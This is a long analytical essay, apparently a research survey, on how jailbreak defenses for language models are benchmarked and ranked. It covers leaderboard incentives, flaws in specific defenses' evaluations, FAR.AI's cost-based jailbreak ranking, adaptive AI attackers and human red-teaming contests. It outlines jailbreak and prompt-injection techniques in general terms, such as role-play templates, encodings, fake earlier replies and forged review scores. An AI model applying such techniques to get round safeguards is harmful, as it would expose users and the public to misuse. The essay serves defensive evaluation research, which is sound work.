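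They suggest that researchers who want to measure scientific progress should study narrower problems with clear rules, such as a contest that allows only a fixed-length prefix before each harmful request. Those limits would make something like AutoAttack more feasible, though the winning defense could still fail against an attacker who ignores them. The image version of this narrow problem remains unsolved after a decade.

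### An experiment with a fresh suite

Whether defense authors have overfitted to jailbreak suites is easier to test. Researchers could do for JailbreakBench or HarmBench what Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet: write new requests by the old recipe and rerun the published defenses on them. Zhou and colleagues came near to this when they tested RPO on both suites, but HarmBench covers a wider range of requests, so the two tests differed in more than freshness. Nasr and colleagues used new attacks that were also much stronger than the old ones. A clean experiment would change one thing at a time:

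| | Old attacks | New attacks, equally strong without a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests | Repeats the published test | Shows fitting to the attacks |
| New requests | Shows fitting to the requests | Shows the combined effect |

The new requests would have to match the old ones in topic and in how clearly harmful they are. The ImageNet experiment shows how easily such matching can fail, so people should rate both sets before anyone runs a defense. Every cell also needs results for the undefended model. If the attack success rate rises from 60% to 70% without a defense and from 5% to 7% with one, the new requests are probably easier to exploit. If it rises sharply only with the defense, the defense is probably overfitted to the old test.

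One judge should score every response, and people should check a sample from each defense. The target models should be ones that the attacks often jailbreak.

The suite would need to be larger than JailbreakBench. Distinguishing a true success rate of 2% from one of 5%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, takes nearly 600 independent requests per defense. Testing both defenses on the same requests could reduce this number somewhat. A hundred requests would be enough to detect an increase from 5% to 30%, but not to check the order of adjacent defenses near the top of the ranking.

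Much of the software already exists in the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues and in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Most of the new work would be writing the requests, matching their difficulty and labeling the responses. The experiment should also include an adaptive attack on each defense, since a defense could pass all four cells and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

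## How rankings may shape what authors test and report

Ranking defenses by attack success rate gives researchers a reason not to run an adaptive attack on their own defense before publishing. A leaderboard shows one rate per defense, and lower is better. If a request counts as broken when any attack in the test works, adding another attack can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. A researcher who adds a strong adaptive attack and reports the result will therefore tend to rank below a rival with an equally good defense who didn't.

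In a made-up example with 100 requests, defenses A and B are equally good, and C is worse than both. Only B's authors run the adaptive attack.

| Defense | Broken by static attacks | Broken if an adaptive attack is added | Rate its authors report | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 (nobody checked) | 2% | 1 |
| C | 10 | 70 (nobody checked) | 10% | 2 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 40% | 3 |

B comes last even though it would beat C on either test. A smaller version of this happened to RPO, because Wizwand's PAIR ranking lists its higher rate, which came from an adaptive test.

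Sorting defenses by reported attack success rate puts lightly tested ones near the top, even if their authors are honest and don't know the ranking exists. The incentive argument is that authors also foresee this effect and choose weaker tests because of it. Finding weakly tested defenses at the top of a ranking would confirm the sorting effect, but it wouldn't show that any author had chosen weaker tests because of it.

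The argument also depends on how a ranking combines results from different attacks. If it averages them, authors can improve their score by adding a weak attack. For example, a defense with attack success rates of 10% and 20% against two attacks averages 15%, and adding a third attack that never works lowers the average to 10%.

### What would weaken the incentive

If reviewers reject papers without adaptive tests, A and C will not be published in their current form. *Revisiting JBShield* already treats such tests as necessary for credible claims, and Nasr and colleagues hope that their retests will raise the standard. But authors can meet such a requirement with a weak attack. Most of the broken image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied had come with an adaptive test.

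Authors also risk embarrassment if someone else breaks their defense. Testing only on static attacks benefits authors if the gain from a higher rank exceeds the harm from a public failure multiplied by its probability. That probability is low for a defense that is hard to install or that nobody cares about. Nasr and colleagues urge authors to release defenses that people can easily send prompts to, which would make failures quicker to find.

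A high rank does little for authors if readers ignore rankings. A company choosing a filter may care more about its price and how often it blocks customers than about its rank, and a reviewer may never have heard of the leaderboard.

### Four defenses at the top of the rankings

The leaders of Wizwand's jailbreak-defense rankings in June 2026 included these four defenses:

- SAGE adds instructions that tell the model to check each request for harm before answering. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, introduced it.
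- SafeDecoding, from the paper *SafeDecoding* (2024), shifts the model's first two tokens toward those preferred by a copy trained to refuse.
- SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced, sends randomly altered copies of the prompt to the model and takes a majority vote.
- Certified Semantic Smoothing hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each of many copies and also takes a vote. It comes from Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*.

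The papers describe these tests:

| Defense | Harmful requests | Judge | Attempt budget | Adaptive attack | Check for lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 50 from AdvBench, 100 from JailbreakBench | Refusal phrases, plus a GPT-4o harm score | Main settings from the attacks' own papers | None listed | Exam questions, school math, ratings of helpfulness |
| SafeDecoding | 50 from AdvBench for the main attacks, plus other sets | Refusal phrases, plus a GPT-4 harm score | Settings from the attacks' own papers | None listed | Two tests of general helpfulness |
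| SmoothLLM | AdvBench, and JailbreakBench for PAIR | A yes-or-no judge | About 256,000 queries per GCG string | GCG against a stand-in for the defense | Four general benchmarks |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | 100 from JailbreakBench, about 100 from AdvBench | A version of Llama Guard 3, plus phrase matching | No number given | None listed, but a proof offered | Exam questions |

Only SmoothLLM's paper describes an adaptive attack. GCG relies on calculating how small changes to a prompt affect the output, and SmoothLLM's random edits make that calculation impossible. Robey and colleagues therefore attacked a smoother imitation of the defense and sent the resulting prompts to the real one. These prompts did no better than ordinary GCG prompts, which could mean that the defense is strong or that the imitation was too different from it. PAIR, another attack in the same paper, was more effective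 even though nobody had adapted it to the defense. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. A "yes" in the adaptive column is therefore weak evidence that anyone tried hard to break the defense.

SAGE leads Wizwand's largest ranking of jailbreak defenses with a score of 0 on JailbreakBench's requests. Wizwand likely took this score from Ding and colleagues' paper. If so, it comes from a test without jailbreaks, because they sent JailbreakBench's requests to the models unchanged and applied their seven jailbreaks only to AdvBench requests. On the unchanged requests, SAGE's attack success rate was 0% on two of the three small models in their main comparison and 1% on the third, but the rates on these models were only 8% to 13% with no defense. With jailbreaks, SAGE's rate on Gemma 2 was 14% against PAIR and 18% against a collection of role-play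 templates.

The judge may also have favored SAGE. SAGE tells the model to start each refusal with "I cannot assist with this request because", and "I cannot" is on the judge's list of refusal phrases. Some rival defenses leave the wording to the model, so the judge can count their refusals as successful attacks. In one test on DeepSeek R1, phrase matching gave SAGE an attack success rate of 0% and its rival Self-Reminder 56%, but GPT-4o gave both the lowest possible average harm score.

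The judge may have helped SafeDecoding in another way. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count such a response as safe. With SafeDecoding on the Guanaco model, the DeepInception attack had a success rate of only 2%, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. Wizwand's AutoDAN ranking lists SafeDecoding at 0%. The SafeDecoding paper reports 0% on three models, but also 10% on Guanaco and 40% on Dolphin, the model without safety training.

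Certified Semantic Smoothing leads its ranking with an attack success rate of 0.1%. The ranking has 21 results and the paper's main table has 21 rows, so the ranking probably repeats that table. The 0.1% comes from a setting that keeps only 30% of the prompt's tokens, which lowers accuracy on harmless questions from 96.5% to 68.2%. Cheng and colleagues don't recommend that setting. They prefer to keep 70% of the tokens, a sensible compromise that gives an attack success rate of 1.2% against GCG and an accuracy of 94.1%. Another table in the paper gives much lower accuracies for the same two settings, 56.1% and 67.9%.

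Cheng and colleagues offer a proof instead of testing an adaptive attack. It is meant to show that no attacker can change the verdict by editing up to a certain number of tokens, 14.6 on average at the 70% setting. The proof doesn't support that figure, though such a guarantee would be more valuable than any test. If an attacker changes one token to something that always makes the model comply, a system that keeps 70% of the tokens at random will keep that token in 70% of the copies, so the attacker wins the vote.

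The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the edited tokens. The proof works only if the winning verdict leads by more than 2 − 2ρ, as a share of the copies. With one edited token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1. The theorem uses a lower threshold, 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't follow from the proof.

All four papers check whether the defense makes the model less useful, although attack success rates don't reward this check. Robey and colleagues, for example, report that one setting of SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. General benchmarks can also expose severe over-refusal. In the SafeDecoding paper, a rival defense that asks the model to check its own answers lowered Llama 2's score on a conversation test from 6.38 to 1.31 out of 10. But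 these benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they could miss a defense that makes the model refuse to explain how household chemicals react.

The papers thus include weaknesses that the rankings omit. Their authors could have left out the 14%, the 40% and the 31 failed refusals if they had wanted to hide them. In at least one case, the authors may not have produced the leading score. Wizwand lists SmoothLLM as blocking 98% of PAIR attacks on AdvBench, but Robey and colleagues tested PAIR on JailbreakBench's requests. The 98% probably comes from a later paper that used SmoothLLM for comparison.

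### Evidence from larger groups of papers

Four papers picked for their high rank can't show how defense authors usually behave. Surveys cover more papers, but those cited here describe common practice without counting how many papers follow it. In *SoK*, a review of filters and other guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write that most evaluations concentrate on how well a guardrail blocks particular benchmarks and often overlook the delay it adds, the computing power it uses and the requests it wrongly blocks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cites four defenses whose papers left out adaptive attacks. Without the number of papers checked, these four can't show how common the omission is.

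Researchers could directly measure, for each year, the share of jailbreak-defense papers that include an adaptive attack and the share that test for over-refusal. Tramèr and colleagues were able to cite such figures for image defenses, where adaptive testing became nearly universal within about three years.

Some authors have openly fitted a defense to popular attacks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which describes a different method from Certified Semantic Smoothing, used a training set that included prompts from GCG and PAIR. Training on known attacks is a reasonable way to build a defense, but low success rates for those attacks are then weak evidence that the defense will stop new ones.

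Other authors have chosen scoring rules that make defenses look much worse, which they would not have done if they were thinking only of their rank. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) made its filters strict enough to block every successful jailbreak in the test, then measured how many ordinary requests they would refuse. One defense had failed on only 1 of 321 static attacks, an attack success rate of 0.3% on an ordinary leaderboard. But the filter had rated that one jailbreak completely harmless, so blocking it would have meant refusing every request, and the defense received a false refusal rate of 100%.

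### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general-purpose models, provides more direct evidence of selective reporting. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which the NeurIPS conference later accepted. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4.

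Private testing lets a company benefit from the winner's curse even if all its versions are equally good. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9σ. Singh and colleagues confirmed the problem by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

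The site's operators dispute much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that the error margins of the two identical models overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from noise if it can choose the higher of two scores. The operators also say that their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use them.

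The main disagreement is over how much companies gain. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20. By the formula above, these gains require a σ of about 65 and about 27, so they can't both come from the same assumptions. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the companies' private scores, so they measured how often companies had the chance to choose among versions, but not how much each company gained.

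Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the operators run the site and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, was disappointed that the operators' first replies on social media did not address cherry-picking. In their longer response, the operators address it and promise to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

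On Chatbot Arena, a lucky score tends to fall back as people keep voting, but a rate that a jailbreak aggregator copies from a paper stays the same until someone reruns the test and the site picks up the new result. Defense authors can also try as many versions of a defense as they like on their own computers. They therefore have at least as much opportunity to report results selectively as Arena's companies did, though probably less money at stake. This doesn't show that they do so.

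### The case for shared rankings

Without shared suites, authors would have even more freedom to choose their tests, as they did before HarmBench. Wang and colleagues still describe guardrail research as fragmented, with many teams building methods for their own settings. Authors who use a common set of requests can't make a test easier by picking their own requests, though the test may still be weak in other ways.

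Rankings also make doubtful claims easier to find. A reader who sees SAGE at 0% can quickly learn from the paper that the JailbreakBench test used plain requests. Someone planning a retest can start with the top-ranked defenses, and public requests and code let them repeat the original test before running their own. Researchers attacked Circuit Breakers again within weeks of its publication, partly because its model and benchmark were public.

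Much of the harm comes from how sites summarize papers, which the sites could change. In *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) found that most systems for building leaderboards from papers keep only each paper's best score. They warn that this can give a biased picture and leave out negative results, and they recommend including every result, along with details such as the model and its settings. Wizwand seems to do part of this already by listing many rows from the same table, but its index shows only the leader. If the index also showed accuracy on harmless questions, readers would see how much of that accuracy Certified Semantic Smoothing gave up to reach 0.1%.

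### Whether rankings caused the weak tests

Static testing is older than today's aggregators. The tests of SmoothLLM and SafeDecoding date from October 2023 and February 2024, about two years before Wizwand began publishing rankings, and weak tests of image defenses are older still. Wizwand therefore could not have influenced these authors, but Papers with Code could have, because it was running throughout that time.

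Habit is a simpler explanation for some of these choices. The SafeDecoding team took its 50 AdvBench requests from earlier work on PAIR and its list of refusal phrases largely from the paper that introduced GCG. Ding and colleagues then followed SafeDecoding in both. Copying an earlier test saves work and lets authors compare their results with older ones. Papers also rank the new defense against other defenses in their own tables, which gives authors a reason to prefer an easy test even if no website copies the results.

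None of the studies above separates the influence of aggregators from these other pressures. The closure of Papers with Code in July 2025 offers a way to try. It came without notice, so authors couldn't have changed their plans in advance. Researchers could collect defense papers from before and after the closure and have people who don't know the dates record whether each one includes an adaptive attack and a test for over-refusal. They would also need a comparison group from research areas that had no leaderboard on the site:

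effect = (after − before, areas with a leaderboard) − (after − before, areas without one)

If adaptive testing rose from 40% to 55% of papers in the areas with a leaderboard and from 40% to 50% in the others, the estimated effect of losing the leaderboards would be 5 percentage points. Detecting even the rise from 40% to 55% would take about 170 papers from each period, and detecting the 5-point effect would take many more.

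Timing is also a problem, because Wizwand's rankings appeared less than five months after the closure, and many papers from those months report experiments planned earlier. Nasr and colleagues published their retests in October 2025, which may have led authors to run more adaptive attacks regardless of any leaderboard. If this affected jailbreak research more than the comparison areas, the formula would wrongly count the increase as an effect of the closure. Interviewing authors about how they chose their tests could help separate the effects of the closure and the retests, although few would readily admit to avoiding an attack because it might hurt their rank.

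## Leaderboards that use live attackers or measure the cost of an attack

Authors can't pick an easy test if someone else runs the attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, took this approach in July 2026 with its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
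|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

The leaderboard tests commercial models together with the safeguards their companies have added, so it can't show which safeguard stopped an attack or rank a defense that a researcher has published separately.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

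The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They include role-play stories, text encodings and fake earlier replies in which the model seems to comply. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

A response counts as a success if it complies, addresses the request and contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. Nobody checks whether the instructions would work. A jailbreak is universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per field and dropped those that failed on more than half. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass this screen about 97% of the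 time.

The costs in the table above are simple averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The technical report also has a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who needs only one:

cost ≈ price per try × tries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries each candidate 8 times and gives those that pass this screen another 95 tries. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85%. Suppose a try costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then needs an average of 17.5 tries per candidate (8 + 0.1 × 95), so finding a universal one costs an average of $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50 before any correction.

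The correction raises the cost of an attack when the working jailbreaks resemble one another. This is questionable, because their similarity doesn't affect how quickly someone drawing candidates at random from a fixed pool will find one that works.

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the fields differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyberattacks Grok's weakest field, at $24 per jailbreak. In the more elaborate estimate, jailbreaking Grok on cyberattacks cost $206, more than in any of the other three fields where random search broke it.

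All of these attacks are static, because adaptive attacks would have cost the team too much at this scale. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Skill mattered even without adaptation. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

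### What the $14,000 bound means

No candidate worked against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could not divide by the number of successes and used the 3/n rule instead. If none of 1,000 candidates works, as many as 3 in 1,000 might work in the long run. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 candidates on average to find one that works, and the estimated cost of testing them is the lower bound on the cost of an attack.

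This bound applies to the average cost, so an individual attacker may spend less. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, about one attacker in four would succeed within 100 candidates. The bound also covers only static combinations of the 67 techniques, not adaptive attacks.

The bound for Fable 5 also seems to assume a less efficient attacker than the other prices do. For the fields where random search broke Grok 4.5, the elaborate estimate is $102 to $206 with the eight-request screen and $719 to $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. The Fable 5 bound is $14,200 with or without the screen, although by the published formula screening should cut it to about a thirteenth when almost no candidates pass. If the bound assumes full tests, Fable 5 would still rank above Grok, but the gap between their full-test prices would be at least 15- to 20-fold, not the "over a hundredfold" that FAR.AI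 advertised.

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so Grok and Gemini have the same bound as the two leaders. The judge's high miss rate there may partly explain this result, but it can't have made success impossible, since the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. Its miss rates on Gemini and Grok were similar, at 25% and 23%. The human-labeled sample contained no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, so the judge's miss rate on them is unknown. Still, finding no successes among 200 randomly chosen responses suggests that few attacks on these models worked.

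### Replies and later rankings

Anthropic credited the result to its investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the findings did not assess Gemini comprehensively, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. That is a fair criticism of a ranking that counts every universal jailbreak alike. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use. Such grades might make Gemini's problem look smaller, but the same attacks still failed on two rivals.

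In August 2026, F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. This agreement was useful only briefly, because a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, is third in F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. FAR.AI has promised to update its own ranking as companies release new models.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for later, but *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark built around them. Its 21 scenarios mostly concern prompt injection and leaks of private data, which are closely related to jailbreaks. In one, the target model reviews conference papers, and the attacker tries to get a bad paper accepted by inserting forged scores into the author's reply.

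Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw all the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. These are the success rates against each defender if scoring stops after a given round:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
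| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have shown three nearly perfect defenders. The rates were still rising at round 15, so those figures aren't ceilings either. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues has slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More tries alone would raise the rates, so the team ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those with the same 15 tries but no memory won none. This is good evidence that learning from refusals helps attackers, at least in those scenarios.

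Results from live attacks still depend on what counts as a success. The benchmark uses software checks instead of a language-model judge, and under the main checks Opus has a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.4. A broader check, which looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output, raises Opus's rate to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's to 10.8%, reversing their order. In some of the extra cases, the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

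Which model leads a ranking can also depend on how many scenarios of each kind it includes. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. In the scenario with the forged review scores, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and never against Opus.

### When two defenders face different attackers

The same experiment shows what happens if attackers differ in skill:

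| Attacker | Against Opus | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Every attacker succeeded more often against Gemini than against Opus. But if Opus had faced only Opus as an attacker and Gemini only GPT-5.4, attacks would have succeeded 14.3% of the time against Opus and 6.7% against Gemini, and Gemini would have looked safer.

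Replaying one defender's successful attacks against the others doesn't solve this, because the defender those attacks had already beaten would look much worse than its rivals. Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful battles. The prompts worked in 67% of trials against the original defender but only 12% against the other two.

A better solution is to test every defense against the same group of attackers. Jain and colleagues did this in a public competition in March and April 2026. Teams submitted attack and defense programs, which all ran on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Each defense faced nearly the same 21 attack programs on the same scenarios. Across the 18,422 battles in the final rounds, attack success rates ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, depending on the defense. These rates were almost unrelated to how well the defenses handled harmless requests, though the data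 on harmless requests came from practice tasks and perhaps from other versions of the defenses.

Of these designs, this one comes closest to a fair ranking of defenses under live attack, but first place depends on one scoring rule. The defense at 5.7% crashed, timed out or returned an error in about half its battles, and its rate excludes them. Counting those battles as wins for the attacker, as the competition originally did, raises the rate to about 53% and puts the defense last.

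### Contests with human attackers

Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to attack models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024 and more than $1 million in prizes. The company relaunched the program in October 2026 with another $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Across the 24 models in the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the lowest rate isn't reassuring for a widely used model, because if each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

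A rate per attempt also depends on who takes part and what they do after winning. This problem distorted the rates in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. If the best contestants concentrate on one model, that model will look weaker than it would in a fair comparison. Gray Swan hides the models' names, which makes it harder for contestants to choose targets by reputation but doesn't ensure that every model faces equally skilled attackers.

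Human attackers can also succeed without finding a universal jailbreak. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past safeguards on four major AI platforms. Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026) names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and adds that each test, in spring 2026, took under 12 hours. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because the investigators tested the platforms months earlier and needed only one feasible attack plan from each, as a real attacker may, rather than a method that works on three quarters of requests.

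### Whether AI agents can do the testing

Automated adaptive tests now look cheap enough for a leaderboard. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 battles used about 110 million tokens, and an average battle took less than seven minutes. They didn't record the cost, but it would be about $550 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. The ACE benchmark directly measures how much an autonomous attacker spends. Breaking an agent cost from $0.52 for Grok 4.1 Fast to $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5, gentic.news reported in April 2026, though all six models were budget versions. Large tests no longer require a large team either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) has a single author and ran four families of automated attack across 7,826 harmful requests.

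AI attackers may not be good enough for their failures to show that a defense is strong. Some refuse to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues say limits what their benchmark can find. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that specially trained attackers gradually abandoned their objective during long conversations. Human experts, by contrast, can keep working for hours. Davies puts the time to jailbreak a model for biological misuse at about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

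Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful prompts with three AI attackers as with the best one alone, but this took three times as many battles. A leaderboard could run several AI attackers against every defense and then send the top-ranked ones to human experts, so that people spend their time on the defenses that automated attacks no longer break.

### How the designs compare

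| | Fixed suite | FAR.AI's cost ranking | AI attackers (Jain and colleagues) | Human contests (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others repeat the test? | Yes, with the same prompts | Only in part, since the report withholds details of the attacks | Yes, but live attacks will differ each time | No, the same crowd won't reassemble |
| Main expense | Few model queries | About $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini in the random search | About 110 million tokens | Prizes and staff |
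| Access needed | The defense's code or a working service | A public service | A public service or submitted code | A service that the organizers can offer to contestants |
| Secrecy of attacks | Public | Full details for developers, governments and approved researchers | Public | Private test items |
| Main cause of aging | Defenses fitted to known prompts | New models and patched techniques | New models and better attackers | New models and new tactics |

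The dollar figures for FAR.AI come from multiplying the average cost by the number of jailbreaks found.

Keeping test prompts secret protects against the overfitting that a fixed public suite allows, but outsiders have to trust the organizers because they can't check the results themselves, as they could with a public suite. Withholding prompts that work against current models also has a safety benefit, which is smaller for old attacks on old models.

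Rankings of deployed systems go out of date quickly as new models are released. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which draw on jailbreaks that people have found and checked, listed Meta's Scout and Maverick as the two most jailbroken model families in July 2026. By September, neither was in the top five, and Grok was first. Both lists covered the previous six months, so much of their data should have overlapped. The change may reflect which models 0DIN scanned as much as any change in security, since it ran only about two scans per model.

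### What a cost ranking rewards

A ranking by cost gives developers some useful incentives. They can't improve their place by choosing weak attacks, and memorizing a few prompts won't help much against random draws from 100 million combinations. The surest way to rise in the ranking is to defend against the techniques themselves, which is what FAR.AI wants. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems. That would make a good result more valuable, but it would also give companies more reason to look for shortcuts.

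A provider can improve its model's result by charging more. The formula multiplies by the price of a query, so doubling the price doubles the estimated cost of a jailbreak without blocking any more attacks. A price cut would make the same model look less secure. Reporting the number of queries beside the dollar cost would show when only the price had changed.

The 75% threshold also means a developer gains as much from reducing a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 70% as from stopping it completely, because in both cases the jailbreak no longer counts as universal. An attacker with one request would still have a good chance of success at 70%.

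Companies could also focus their defenses on the 67 techniques. FAR.AI gave developers the full details before publication so that they could fix their models. This was responsible, but it makes the next test easier to pass unless new techniques are added. A high price may therefore show only that a company has prepared for this toolkit, though a low price is still convincing evidence of a weakness.

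The ranking tests only harmful requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question would do very well in that field. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also scores whether models answer harmless requests. FAR.AI could add a similar check by sending each model ordinary questions from the same five fields and publishing the refusal rate next to the cost.
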